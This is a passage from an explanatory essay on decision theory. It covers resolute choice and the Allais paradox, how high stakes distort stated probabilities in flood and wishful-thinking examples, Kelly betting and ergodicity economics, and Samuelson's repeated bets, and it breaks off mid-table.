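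The philosopher Edward McClennen replied that a rational agent can be resolute, choosing the best plan at the start and keeping to it. Such an agent pays a penny to move the switch to B and leaves it there when the coin lands tails. She gets the gamble she wanted and doesn't waste any money.

The economist Mark Machina went further and argued in 1989 that she need not even want to move the switch back. *Risk* describes his example of a mother with one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for the treat than give it to either child, because a toss is fair. If Abbie won and the mother ignored the past, she would prefer to toss again, and she would never stop tossing. She stops after one toss because Ben has had his chance. Similarly, an agent's preferences after the coin lands tails can take into account the risk she has already run.

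Defenders of independence answer McClennen that the toss has already ruled out heads, and that the agent now prefers the certain million to what she has. Her earlier preference explains why she made the plan, but it's unclear why it should still guide her when nobody else is relying on her to keep to it.

Machina's version avoids this difficulty, but it needs an explanation of why the past risk matters. The mother can point to Ben's fair chance, which still matters after the toss, but it is harder to explain why someone who would normally insist on a certain million should stop caring about certainty because a coin might have landed heads. That person has also survived many other risks, from childhood illnesses to busy roads. If all those risks count, the person's preferences today could depend on every danger they have ever faced.

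These answers suggest that resoluteness has drawbacks, but they don't show that it is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a proof by the economist Peter Hammond that agents who don't maximise expected utility will be either inconsistent over time or non-consequentialist, meaning roughly that they let something besides the remaining consequences affect their choices. Someone who accepts Allais's reasoning can choose to be non-consequentialist. The premise that she must ignore the heads she might have got is very close to independence, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts independence.

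The switch argument works against someone who would actually pay both pennies, and it may help people notice that they don't endorse their first reactions. The experiments offer some support for this. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that people are about 21 percentage points more likely to show the common-ratio pattern when they see simple probabilities than when they see the gamble in stages.

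### Describing the outcomes more fully

Another response is to keep expected utility theory but describe the outcomes in more detail. An agent who turns down a certain million and wins nothing may bitterly regret it. She will probably regret it much less if she had only a 50% chance of a million to begin with. We can therefore treat "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" as different outcomes with different utilities.

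Suppose $5 million has a utility of 1.15 and regret lowers the utility of nothing from 0 to $-0.4$. The gamble in the first choice is then worth $0.9\times 1.15-0.1\times 0.4=0.995$, slightly less than the certain million. In the second choice, the riskier option is worth $0.45\times 1.15=0.5175$, against 0.5 for the safer one. If $5 million had a utility of 1.25, as before, the certain million would be better only if regret lowered the utility of nothing below $-1.25$, a larger change than the gain from winning $5 million.

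Yudkowsky accepts that people can value feelings such as certainty, but doubts that a minute of comfort is a good reason to give up a chance at millions. This is a fair criticism of someone who cares only about how the next minute feels, but regret can last for years, and avoiding it could be worth a lot.

Feelings can't explain every case. In *Risk*, a person near the end of his life chooses between gambles that will pay out to his children after he dies. He won't be there to regret anything, and his children will never learn of the choice, but he might still make the Allais choices. To fit his preferences, the outcome would have to include the fact that he took a risk when a safe option was available. He can care about this fact even though it isn't a later effect of his choice.

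If we can add facts like this whenever we need them, we can make any choices fit the theory, just as we could for the woman who swapped fruit in a circle. To limit this, John Broome proposed treating two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This rules out arbitrary distinctions. But we then have to decide whether it is rational to care about certainty before we can say whether the Allais choices violate independence, so we can't use independence to make that decision.

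Fuller descriptions also create impossible gambles, much as Savage's remedy created impossible acts. For example, no lottery could lead to "Abbie gets the treat without a lottery". Bolker and Jeffrey's theory avoids this problem because it doesn't use lotteries. In 2017, Richard Bradley and Orri Stefánsson extended it to include propositions about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. An agent who wins nothing can then care that she could have had a guaranteed million, and still satisfy the theory.

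Redescribing the outcomes also weakens the switch argument, as it weakened the money pump for the woman with the fruit. If a certain million is worth more to the agent than a million she might have lost on a coin toss, she may have got something she wanted for her second penny.

Redescription is more informative when the same description has to explain several choices. If regret lowers this agent's utility for winning nothing to $-0.4$, she should prefer a 95% chance of $5 million to $1 million for certain, because the gamble's expected utility is $0.95\times 1.15-0.05\times 0.4=1.0725$. If she refuses the gamble, we have misjudged her utilities or how her regret depends on the odds.

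## What goes wrong when how bad something would be affects how likely it is said to be?

An agent who uses decision weights can be very cautious about a 10% chance of getting nothing and still believe that the chance is 10%. In everyday arguments, people often express caution by changing the probability they state. They call a disaster "likely" when they mean it is worth guarding against, or "unlikely" when they mean they can ignore it.

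Suppose a house has a 2% chance of flooding next year. A flood would cost the owner £50,000, and barriers that would keep the water out cost £600 for the year. These sums are small beside her wealth, so we can treat utility as proportional to money. Without barriers, her expected loss is $0.02\times 50{,}000=1{,}000$ pounds, so she should buy them. In general, if the barriers cost $C$, a flood would cost $L$ and its probability is $p$, the barriers are worth buying when $pL>C$, or

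$$p>\frac{C}{L}=\frac{600}{50{,}000}=1.2\%.$$

We can call 1.2% her action threshold. She decides by comparing it with the 2%. The threshold depends on what the barriers and a flood would cost, while the 2% depends on the evidence about the river and the ground.

### Mistakes about a flood

One mistake is to conclude that a flood must be likely because buying flood barriers is wise. If the chance of a flood is 2% a year, the buyer can expect to stay dry in 49 years out of 50. The University of Hong Kong's teaching page *Probability and utility* describes someone who takes an umbrella although the chance of rain is only 20%, because he would lose ten times as much utility by being caught in the rain without it as by carrying it unnecessarily.

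This mistake can harm other people who use the owner's figure. Her neighbour would lose just as much in a flood, but his barriers would cost £2,000, so his threshold is 4%. If she tells him a flood is likely, he may spend £2,000 to avoid an expected loss of £1,000.

The opposite mistake is to refuse the barriers because a flood is unlikely, even though a 2% chance is above her threshold. Refusing would be reasonable only if she thought the chance was below 1.2% or a flood would cost less than £30,000.

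People can also argue from the stakes alone and leave out the probability. The University of Hong Kong asks students to assess an argument that it was irrational to keep eating British beef after fourteen people had died of a brain disease they may have caught from infected beef. The reason given is that dying of the disease is terrible, while beef is at most slightly nicer than pork. But if dying is a million times as bad as giving up beef, giving it up makes sense only if the chance of dying from eating it is above one in a million. The conclusion doesn't follow without an estimate of that chance.

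A more subtle mistake is to count caution twice, in both the probability and the loss. Suppose the owner raises her estimate of the chance of a flood to 5% "to be safe". She also counts the loss as £150,000 instead of £50,000, because a flood would destroy family photographs and force her out for months.

| | Loss counted as £50,000 | Loss counted as £150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance taken as 2% | £1,000 | £3,000 |
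| Chance taken as 5% | £2,500 | £7,500 |

Tripling the loss may be reasonable, because the utility of a flood should include everything she would mind about it. That alone makes protection worth up to £3,000. But she has no new evidence about the river, so raising the chance to 5% counts her dislike of floods a second time. Neither adjustment alone would justify paying a builder £4,000 a year for a permanent wall, but the two together would. This can easily happen in an organisation, where an engineer inflates the probability and a manager who doesn't know this then inflates the loss.

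It is also unclear which direction is safe. A shopkeeper who might order a stock of pumps would lose money if the year stayed dry, so his "safe" figure would be below 2%, even though the chance of a flood is the same for both of them.

The last mistake is to argue about how likely a loss is when the disagreement is about its size. Suppose the owner's husband thinks a flood would cost only £20,000, because their furniture is old and they could stay with his sister. His threshold is then 3%. They both put the chance of a flood at 2%, so she wants the barriers and he doesn't. If she argues that it could easily flood and he replies that it hardly ever does, they could pay for a survey of the river and still disagree. They need to discuss what the furniture is worth and whether they could stay with his sister.

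Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes the reverse case, in which people share values but disagree about the facts. Someone who thinks banning guns would reduce crime may decide that an opponent doesn't care about victims, when the opponent expects a ban to increase crime. Yudkowsky partly blames ordinary language, since a man can say he "wants" his sister to survive and also "wants" to give her penicillin, although the second wish depends on a belief about what penicillin does. "We need flood barriers" similarly combines a belief about the river with a view about how bad a flood would be.

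To check for these mistakes, we can vary the stakes, keep the evidence the same, and see whether the stated probability changes. We might ask the owner how likely a flood would be if the house were empty and due for demolition. The river would be the same, so she should still say 2%. If she says 5% for her home and 2% for the empty house, the extra three points come from how much she would mind a flood. We have to rely on what she says because we can't separate probability from utility using her choices alone.

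She might also notice what we are doing and repeat her first answer to seem consistent. Psychologists often avoid this by giving different people different stakes and comparing their answers.

### Do people expect what they want?

Before the 1932 American presidential election, 93% of Roosevelt's supporters and 73% of Hoover's predicted that their own candidate would win. Krizan and Windschitl (2007), in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism*, point out that figures like these don't show that wishes cause beliefs. What people know about a candidate could affect both their vote and their forecast, and some people come to support whoever they expect to win. To test whether desire has an effect, an experimenter has to control what people want.

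In 1951 the psychologist Rose Marks used packs of cards to test whether children's expectations depended on what they stood to gain or lose. She told them what proportion of each pack had pictures, from 10% to 90%. Drawing a picture won a point with some packs and lost one with others. Before each draw, she asked the children what they really believed would happen. When 10% of the cards had pictures, almost half the children expected to draw one if it would win them a point, and none did if it would lose them one. Francis Irwin repeated the experiment with students in 1953 and found a much smaller difference. On average, 61% predicted the marked card when it would win them points and 48% when it would lose them points.

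Krizan and Windschitl combined the results of 12 samples of adults who predicted outcomes in games of chance. The odds that someone would predict an outcome were 2.26 times as high when they wanted it. So if half of a group predicted a card that would cost them money, we would expect about 69% to predict the same card if it would win them money. Rewarding or urging people to be accurate made no clear difference.

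When researchers instead asked how likely an outcome was, or how confident people were of it, the average effect of desire across nine samples was only 0.01 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12). About half of the effects were negative, meaning that people rated an outcome as less likely when they wanted it.

Someone who has to predict which of two equally likely cards will be drawn may as well guess the one she would like. Her guess doesn't imply that she thinks its chance is above 50%. Windschitl, Smith and colleagues (2010) developed this explanation in *The Desirability Bias In Predictions* and tested it in five experiments. They argue that people are often realistic about how likely an outcome is, but lean towards what they want when a prediction is arbitrary. This fits the combined results, in which desire tended to matter most when the chance was near 50%. It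 explains the predictions of Marks's children less well, because predicting a picture from a pack with 10% pictures isn't an arbitrary guess. But the children may have been telling Marks what they hoped for. The psychologist Julian Rotter objected in 1954 that people in these experiments had little reason to separate their expectations from their wishes.

In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) tested directly for wishful thinking in probability judgements. In four experiments, they showed people a grid or a jar of beads in two colours and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. People did not give higher probabilities when that colour would win them money than when it would lose them money. In two of the experiments, they gave lower ones. Across roughly 1,300 judgements in the whole series, only about 30% showed wishful thinking.

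Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Amar (2008), in *Predicting World Cup Results*, looked for wishful thinking in football, where it ought to be easy to find. They asked people to estimate teams' chances in the 2002 and 2006 tournaments, and promised them money if a randomly chosen team won its next match. People gave that team a higher chance than did those who would be paid if its opponent won. But a further experiment suggested that the promise worked by drawing people's attention to one team. If so, people were more optimistic because they had thought more about that team's strengths, not because they wanted the money.

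Krizan and Windschitl did find a small effect, of 0.20 standard deviations, in five samples that judged the likelihood of more natural events. But the results varied a good deal between studies, and people have more room to gather evidence selectively about events outside the laboratory. The evidence that wanting something directly makes it seem more probable is therefore weak, and much weaker than the evidence that it affects what people guess will happen.

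### Do people think worse outcomes are more likely?

Researchers have tested severe outcomes, such as the flood, less often than prizes. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) set out to test them in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, using a probability that every participant could see. Harris's doctoral thesis, *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), gives the details.

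In one experiment, people saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree in an orchard. One colour marked trees with bad apples, and there were too many cells to count. Some people were told the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and others were told they just tasted sour. They all estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter would pick a bad apple if she chose at random. The grids were identical, but people gave higher estimates when told the apples were poisonous.

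This happened in three experiments, with 73, 100 and 227 people after exclusions. But the effect was small. The kind of apple accounted for about 9% of the variation between people in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third.

Harris then changed the story to one in which a plane is running out of fuel and must drop its bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map. The bomb is harmless if it lands in the river, but otherwise it explodes, either in a crowded city or in empty fields. This time people gave similar probability estimates for the city and the fields, in two experiments with 61 and 110 people.

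Harris noticed that the farmer could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, while nobody could redirect the bomb, which might explain why poison raised the estimates and a bombed city didn't. So the next experiment always used poisonous apples but varied whether the estimate could help. Some people read that the farmer had no options left. Others read that he wanted their estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting his daughter. The second group gave higher estimates, except when nearly all the trees were poisonous.

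A final experiment tested the idea on 205 people with another story, about debris falling from air force training flights onto either a crowded town or wasteland. People gave higher probability estimates for the town than for the wasteland when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for advice. The estimates didn't clearly differ when the air force had to use that site anyway. The overall test for an interaction between severity and control wasn't significant, so the evidence comes from comparisons that Harris had planned in advance.

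Harris explains the pattern by the consequences of getting the estimate wrong. If people put the chance of poison too low, the farmer may not build the fence and his daughter may die, whereas if they put it too high, he builds a fence he didn't need. When one error is so much worse than the other, it can be sensible to lean towards the less harmful one.

Suppose, in the flood example, that the owner's 2% comes from thinking her house is equally likely to stand on low ground, where the chance of a flood is 3.5%, or on high ground, where it is 0.5%. She has to give a single figure for the true chance on her ground, and the penalty for each percentage point of underestimate is three times the penalty for each point of overestimate. Her best answer is 3.5%, because lowering it by a point reduces the penalty by one unit if she is on high ground but adds three if she is on low ground. Her probability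 of a flood is still 2%, the average of the two chances.

So a high estimate in these experiments may not reflect a high degree of belief. Harris concludes that severity doesn't distort people's underlying probabilities, which is supported by the finding that it had no effect when nobody could act. Four other experiments with desirable outcomes in the same kind of grid found no effect either. But the experiments recorded only what people reported, so they don't show whether those who gave higher figures also kept a more accurate one in mind.

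An estimate that leans towards caution can mislead the person who receives it, even if giving it was sensible. If the farmer builds a fence whenever the figure is above a level that nobody can change, a cautious figure may protect his daughter. But if he multiplies the figure by how terrible her death would be, he counts caution twice, as the engineer and the manager did. An adviser can avoid this by reporting 2% with the range 0.5% to 3.5%, and leaving the farmer or the house owner to weigh the loss.

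Bad outcomes also affect what people say afterwards. Kneer and Skoczeń, in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 people. When an action had led to harm, people judged that the harm had been more probable than they did when the outcome was neutral, and this affected how much they blamed the person responsible. Some revision can be reasonable. If the owner's house does flood, it is now seven times as likely to be on low ground as on high ground, so the chance was probably higher than she thought. Her new estimate of what it had been is

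$$\tfrac78\times 3.5\%+\tfrac18\times 0.5\%\approx 3.1\%.$$

But to decide whether she was careless, a court needs the 2% that she could have known beforehand.

### A slight chance of warts

People often put probabilities into words, and the stakes can change how listeners read them. Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, found that people's readings depended on both how severe an event was and how common they thought it was. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe one of the experiments. People imagined that a doctor had told them there was, for example, a "slight chance" of warts, a stomach ulcer or skin cancer, and gave the numerical probability they thought the doctor had in mind. They tended to give higher numbers for more severe conditions.

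The people who seemed to overestimate the chance of cancer were interpreting someone else's words, which is a different task from judging a chance. A doctor may say "possibly" to soften bad news, and a patient who suspects this can reasonably take the word to mean a higher probability. Fear may not have distorted the patient's own view of how likely the disease is.

A condition's frequency also complicates the comparison. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox (1986), in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*, asked professional weather forecasters to interpret statements about medical cases. The forecasters gave words such as "possible" and "usually" higher numbers when the condition was more common. Serious illnesses tend to be rarer than minor ones, so their rarity should lower the numbers, while their severity seems to raise them. This may help explain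 why Fischer and Jungermann (1996) found lower numbers for more severe events, the opposite of Weber and Hilton's result.

A flood warning containing the phrase "a slight chance" could therefore suggest 5% to someone thinking of her home and 2% to someone thinking of his shed. Giving a number helps but may not remove the problem. Windschitl and Weber gave people an expert's numerical forecast, such as 70%, and then asked how certain the event felt, on a scale without numbers. The context affected these answers too, so two people can repeat the same figure correctly and still differ in how sure they feel.

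The stakes can also affect how much weight people give to a probability they know exactly. In *Exaggerated Risk*, Kusev and colleagues told people the probability and cost of a loss and asked whether they would insure against it. The decision weights that fitted these choices differed from those that fitted equivalent gambles. Since people knew the probabilities, the difference was probably in how they used the numbers, not in how likely they believed the loss to be.

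### When the stakes should affect the probability

The test of changing the stakes works only if the evidence stays the same, and sometimes the stakes are evidence. Suppose a surveyor who has studied the owner's street offers, for £100, to pay her £50,000 if the house floods. If the chance of a flood were 2%, he would lose £900 on average. Unless he is careless or can't pay, he probably thinks the chance is below 0.2%, so she has a reason to lower her own estimate.

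Participants in experiments can reason in the same way. In 1965 Dean Pruitt and Robert Hoge showed people a series of 24 flashes from two lights and asked how likely it was that a particular light would flash next. If it did, people would gain or lose up to 50 cents. The more they stood to gain, the higher the probability they gave. Harris points out that participants may have doubted that a researcher would really take money from them, in which case it was reasonable to expect the winning light more often. The World Cup experiment avoided this problem by picking the team at random, so the promised money was not evidence about who would win. Whenever a stake changes a probability estimate, we can ask whether it would still do so if someone had set the stake by lottery. This is harder to answer when someone claims that the stakes are enormous.

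The stakes can also change what people do, and so change the chance itself. Krizan and Windschitl give the example of a runner who wants to win a race. Her desire is a good reason to expect more success because it will make her train harder. They therefore excluded studies in which people had real control over the outcome. Fear can make an outcome less likely. For example, a town whose hospital stands by the river may keep its flood wall in excellent repair because a flood would be so bad, and floods there may be rarer as a result.

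When a precaution changes the probability of a harm, we have to say whether we mean the probability with the precaution or without it. If the chance of a flood is 0.1% with the wall and 2% without it, the council can't use the 0.1% to argue that the wall is unnecessary, because the decision to keep it depends on the difference between the two figures.

Finally, high stakes can justify gathering more evidence. Suppose a survey could tell the owner whether her house stands on low or high ground. Without it, she buys the barriers for £600. With it, she buys them only if she is on low ground, since her expected loss on high ground is just £250. Her average cost would be

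$$\tfrac12\times 600+\tfrac12\times 250=425$$

pounds, so the survey is worth up to £175. If the barriers cost £6 and a flood £500, her threshold would still be 1.2%, but the survey would be worth only £1.75.

The size of the loss is thus a good reason to find out more, but it isn't evidence of what she will find. The survey will either raise her estimate to 3.5% or lower it to 0.5%, which average to the 2% she started with. If she could predict that more evidence would raise the figure, she should have raised it before looking. She also has to gather evidence fairly. If worry leads her to collect only stories of past floods, she may reason correctly from each one and still end up with too high a figure.

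## What goes wrong when expected value is taken for money, a forecast or an outcome?

Someone who keeps her hopes and fears out of her probabilities and does the arithmetic correctly can still average the wrong quantity or read the result as a prediction.

### Double or nothing

Suppose a gambler has a 51% chance of doubling whatever she stakes and a 49% chance of losing it. If she stakes everything each time, her expected wealth grows by 2% a round. After ten rounds it is $1.02^{10}\approx 1.22$ times what she started with. But she has nothing left unless she wins all ten, and the chance of that is

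$$0.51^{10}\approx 0.0012,$$

or 0.12%. If she does, she has 1,024 times her original wealth, and this one unlikely result accounts for the whole average.

The bet raises her expected wealth, but it may lower her expected utility. If having nothing has a utility of 0, even one round is worth playing only if doubling her wealth multiplies her utility by at least $1/0.51\approx 1.96$. With Cramer's square-root curve, doubling her wealth multiplies her utility by about 1.41, so she should refuse.

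In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen presented Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with a similar game. The stake was the Earth instead of money, with a 51% chance of gaining a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything would disappear. Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, meaning that only its expected amount matters.

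Bankman-Fried first asked whether the two Earths would be in separate universes. If not, people from the first might have settled the second anyway, in which case a copy wouldn't double the value. This was the right question because it concerns the utility of the outcome, not the number of planets. Cowen told him to assume he really would get two Earths, and suggested that if he kept playing he would end up with nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that he might instead end up with "an enormously valuable existence".

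If each doubling is twice as good, accepting ten rounds is consistent. Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* gives an example with lives. Someone who is always indifferent between saving some number of people and an even chance of saving twice as many must, after seven coin tosses, be indifferent between saving one person and a 0.8% chance of saving 128. Anyone who rejects the long gamble must reject at least one of the short ones. But even Bankman-Fried would need to stop somewhere, because although each extra round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, a plan never to stop leaves nothing with probability 1.

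Money is different because people run out of good ways to use it. *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, which discusses another interview with Bankman-Fried, says that someone spending on himself should prefer a certain $1 billion to a gamble with a 90% chance of nothing. A donor can reasonably take more risk, since there are many people to help. Still, Bankman-Fried told Cowen that his fellow donors needed to find new ways to spend money before they could use all the money they were going to have. That suggests the later billions would do less good than the first. Even a small decline is enough to rule out staking a whole fortune on a 51% chance of doubling it, because the doubled fortune would have to do at least 1.96 times as much good as the original.

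At Bankman-Fried's sentencing for fraud in March 2024, the judge described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen (2024) relayed the remark in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. The remark refers to Bankman-Fried's answer to a thought experiment, and such an answer is weak evidence about how someone ran a business. The judge also said that the customers' money was not his to use, which would have been true however good the bets were.

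### How much to stake

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of her wealth a gambler should stake to make it grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a share $f$, a win multiplies her wealth by $1+f$ and a loss multiplies it by $1-f$. Over many rounds she will win close to a proportion $p$ of them, so the logarithm of her wealth grows in each round by about

$$g(f)=p\log(1+f)+(1-p)\log(1-f).$$

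This is highest when $f=2p-1$. With a 51% chance of winning, she should stake 2% of whatever she has at the time. Over 1,000 rounds she will typically win about 510.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth after 1,000 rounds | Wealth after exactly 510 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.22 times the start | 1.16 times the start |
| 2% | 1.49 times | 1.22 times |
| 4% | 2.22 times | no change |
| 10% | 7.4 times | 0.05 times |
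| 100% | about 400 million times | nothing |

Expected wealth keeps rising with the stake, but at 4% the typical gambler makes no progress, and above that she loses.

Kelly's rule matches Bernoulli's logarithmic utility because $g(f)$ is also the expected change in the logarithm of the gambler's wealth from a single round. A gambler with logarithmic utility would therefore stake 2% even if she could play only once. Kelly reached the same figure without assuming anything about utility, an idea he thought too general to help with his problem, as Ole Peters recounts in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011).

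With another utility curve, the best stake is different. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, works through an investor's choice between a risky fund and a safe one, using the utility function

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},$$

where a higher $\gamma$ means more caution and the logarithm takes the place of this formula at $\gamma=1$. If the risky fund's expected return is $\mu$, the safe return is $r$ and the volatility is $\sigma$, the investor should put a share $(\mu-r)/(\gamma\sigma^2)$ of her wealth in the risky fund. The share that makes her wealth grow fastest is $(\mu-r)/\sigma^2$. Say the risky fund returns 4 percentage points more on average and has a volatility of 20%. The growth rule puts everything in it, while someone with $\gamma=2$ puts in half. She gives up some long-run growth for smaller swings, and that isn't a mistake if she minds the swings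 that much.

### Averages over time

Peters, a physicist, thinks the growth rate of wealth should replace expected utility as the basis of decision theory. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2018) describe a bet on a fair coin that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% on heads and lowers it by 40% on tails. Her expected wealth rises by 5% a toss. But one head and one tail multiply her wealth by $1.5\times 0.6=0.9$, so if she keeps playing, she will almost certainly lose about 5% a toss in the long run.

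Peters and Adamou call a quantity ergodic if its average over all possible results equals its average over time. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic. They argue that the 5% gain describes an imaginary crowd of gamblers and is irrelevant to one person, who lives through only one sequence of tosses. They say she should maximise the long-run growth rate of her wealth. This amounts to maximising expected money when gains and losses are fixed sums, and the expected logarithm of wealth when they multiply wealth. On their view, the shape of a person's utility curve comes from her circumstances, not her tastes.

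In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity. The theory ranks probability distributions, including those for choices made only once, and it doesn't require anyone to receive the expected utility. For example, the walker with the umbrella could never have got a utility of 4 by leaving it at home.

The theory also handles repeated bets. Matt Ford points out that we can restate any finite series of them as a single choice if the gambler cares only about her final wealth. Two tosses of the coin give her a 25% chance of 2.25 times her starting wealth, a 50% chance of 0.9 times and a 25% chance of 0.36 times. A gambler with linear utility should accept this combined bet, and one with logarithmic utility should refuse it.

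Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which the growth rate leads to a terrible choice. A person with $10,000 has to pick one of two processes that run for three rounds.

| | What happens in each round | Average growth per round, in powers of ten | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process A | wealth falls to a thousandth, for certain | −3 | a tiny fraction of a cent |
| Process B | wealth rises tenfold, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it is multiplied by $10^{-200{,}000}$ | about −19 | $10 million, with a probability above 99.9% |

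Process A has the higher growth rate, but hardly anyone would choose it. B eventually ruins everyone who continues with it, as Peters could point out, but that is irrelevant to someone who will stop after three rounds. Logarithmic utility also ranks A above B, so the example counts against Bernoulli's curve as well. A defender of expected utility can choose a curve that falls less steeply near zero, whereas someone who always maximises growth has to choose A.

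The experimental evidence is disputed too. Meder et al. (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, gave people about $150 and had them make 312 choices between gambles that added to or subtracted from their total, and another 312 between gambles that multiplied it. People were more cautious with the multiplying gambles, as the growth rule predicts. But Doctor and colleagues object that the analysis treated every choice as if its result were paid out at once, when the experimenters actually applied ten randomly chosen gambles and paid only the final total. The multiplying gambles were also harder to work out, which could have made people more careful.

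Peters and Adamou's coin gamble is a good warning about expected money, but it isn't an argument against averaging utilities. Someone whose utility is linear in money and who accepts the gamble has decided that a small chance of an enormous fortune is worth a near-certain loss. Few people have such preferences, but those who do aren't misled about what will probably happen.

### The average and the typical result

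After 100 tosses of that coin, a gambler who starts with $100 has an expected wealth of about $13,000. That average is correct, but it is a bad forecast of what she will have. If she gets 50 heads and 50 tails, she has 52 cents, and her chance of finishing ahead is about 14%. Roger Farmer, in *The Peters Paradox*, explains that gamblers can almost always lose and still win on average because the largest gains grow so fast.

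The same confusion can affect decisions about lives. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian, in *Expected Utility Maximization*, compare a charity that is certain to save one patient with one that offers an old medicine to 1,000 patients. The medicine has a 1% chance of working on a new strain of the disease, and if it works, it saves all 1,000. The second charity saves ten people in expectation, but it will probably save nobody.

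The second charity would mislead its donors if it promised to save ten lives, but rejecting it just because it will probably fail would also be a mistake. If the first charity picks its patient at random, each of the 1,000 patients has a 0.1% chance of being saved by it and a 1% chance of being saved by the medicine, so they would all prefer the medicine. Repeating the treatment doesn't bring the result closer to the average here, because if the medicine doesn't work on the strain, giving it to another thousand people won't help them.

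Repetition does make a gain more likely when bets are independent, but the economist Paul Samuelson thought that people drew the wrong conclusion from this. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), he described offering his lunch colleagues a coin toss in which they could win $200 or lose $100. One refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but said he would accept 100 such bets. The 100 bets have an expected gain of $5,000, and he would have a more than 99.9% chance of winning at least 34 of them, which is enough to come out ahead.

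Samuelson objected that a high chance of gaining isn't enough, because the colleague could lose up to $10,000. Always choosing the option more likely to leave you better off would mean accepting a 51% chance of winning a million dollars and a 49% chance of losing a million. It can also lead to circular preferences. Suppose one gamble has a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100, while another has a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. By this rule the first gamble is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than the second. But the second is also better than the first, because it does worse only if the $1 gain and the $1 loss occur together, which has a 26% chance of happening.

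He then proved that someone who maximises expected utility and refuses one bet must also refuse 100, provided she would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth she could reach along the way. Whatever happened in the first 99 bets, she would rather skip the last one, so she prefers 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, she prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

The condition is demanding, since Rabin's result implies that someone who refused the bet at every level of wealth would also have to refuse some bets with enormous prizes. The colleague may not have met it. Suppose he counted each dollar below his current wealth as four times as important as each dollar above it.

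| Number of bets | Expected gain in money | Expected gain in utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | −100 |
| 2 | $100 | −50 |
| 3 | $150 | 37.5 |

He would refuse one bet or two, as Samuelson reports he did, but accept three. The proof doesn't apply to him because, once he was $200 ahead, he would take another bet that couldn't put him behind.

Samuelson admitted in a footnote that refusing one bet doesn't always commit someone to refusing a long series, and Ross (1999), in *Adding Risks*, studied when people should accept such a series. But Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson's Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, finds that extra bets can make a series less attractive under standard smooth utility curves, where people accept more risk as they get richer. With a utility of $-1/x$, someone needs wealth of $401 to accept a single bet and $1,103 to accept eleven. The colleague's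 answer can therefore be consistent with expected utility, but the fact that he would probably win isn't enough to make it so.

Samuelson suggested the colleague should have asked for 100 bets at a hundredth of the size, each winning $2 or losing $1. The expected gain would be $50 and the worst loss $100. This spreads one risk over many tosses, while the original proposal adds 99 more risks of the same size. Insurance companies similarly make each owner safer by dividing the risks among more owners, not just by insuring more ships.

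### An act's value is not one of its outcomes

In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who claims that everyone is selfish and cares only about their own state of mind. On this view, a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing he is well. But she might die pushing him out of the path of a truck, and then she won't be happy. The philosopher answers that she must still have valued that choice more, because she attached importance to the decision.

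Yudkowsky calls this a "type error", a programmer's term for using one kind of data where the program needs another. The philosopher made a claim about utilities, which belong to outcomes, but defended it with the expected utility of an act. Any act she chose would have had the highest expected utility, whether she cared about her son or only about herself.

His example about penicillin shows what goes wrong in numbers. A man's sister has a 90% chance of surviving pneumonia if he gives her the drug and a 30% chance if he doesn't. If her survival has a utility of 1 and her death 0, giving it has an expected utility of 0.9. Now suppose he adds the worth of the choice to each of its outcomes, because it is good to do what is best. The expected utility would have to satisfy

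$$EU=0.9+EU,$$

which no number does.

He can still care about having tried to save her. If he would find her death less terrible after giving the drug, he can assign that outcome a utility of 0.1, which makes the expected utility of giving the drug $0.9\times 1+0.1\times 0.1=0.91$. Like regret in the Allais choices, this utility of 0.1 measures how much he cares about a fact, and he has to choose it before he calculates which act is best.

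People also confuse the two when they multiply by a probability twice. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of saving 200 lives, so a foundation's analyst enters 20 under "value". A manager notices that the project is only 10% likely to succeed and reduces the figure to 2. The foundation then prefers a project that is certain to save five people, although the first saves 20 in expectation. The analyst could prevent this by recording the 10% and the 200 separately, and labelling the 20 "expected lives saved, chance of failure included".

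### Multiplying averages

Even someone who multiplies probability by value only once can go wrong if she is unsure of both. Suppose a researcher thinks a problem is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, she will probably fail to solve it, but a solution would be very valuable because nobody else is close. If it is easy, others would soon solve it without her.

| | Chance of success | Value of success | Product |
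|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problem | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Easy problem | 0.5 | 10 | 5 |
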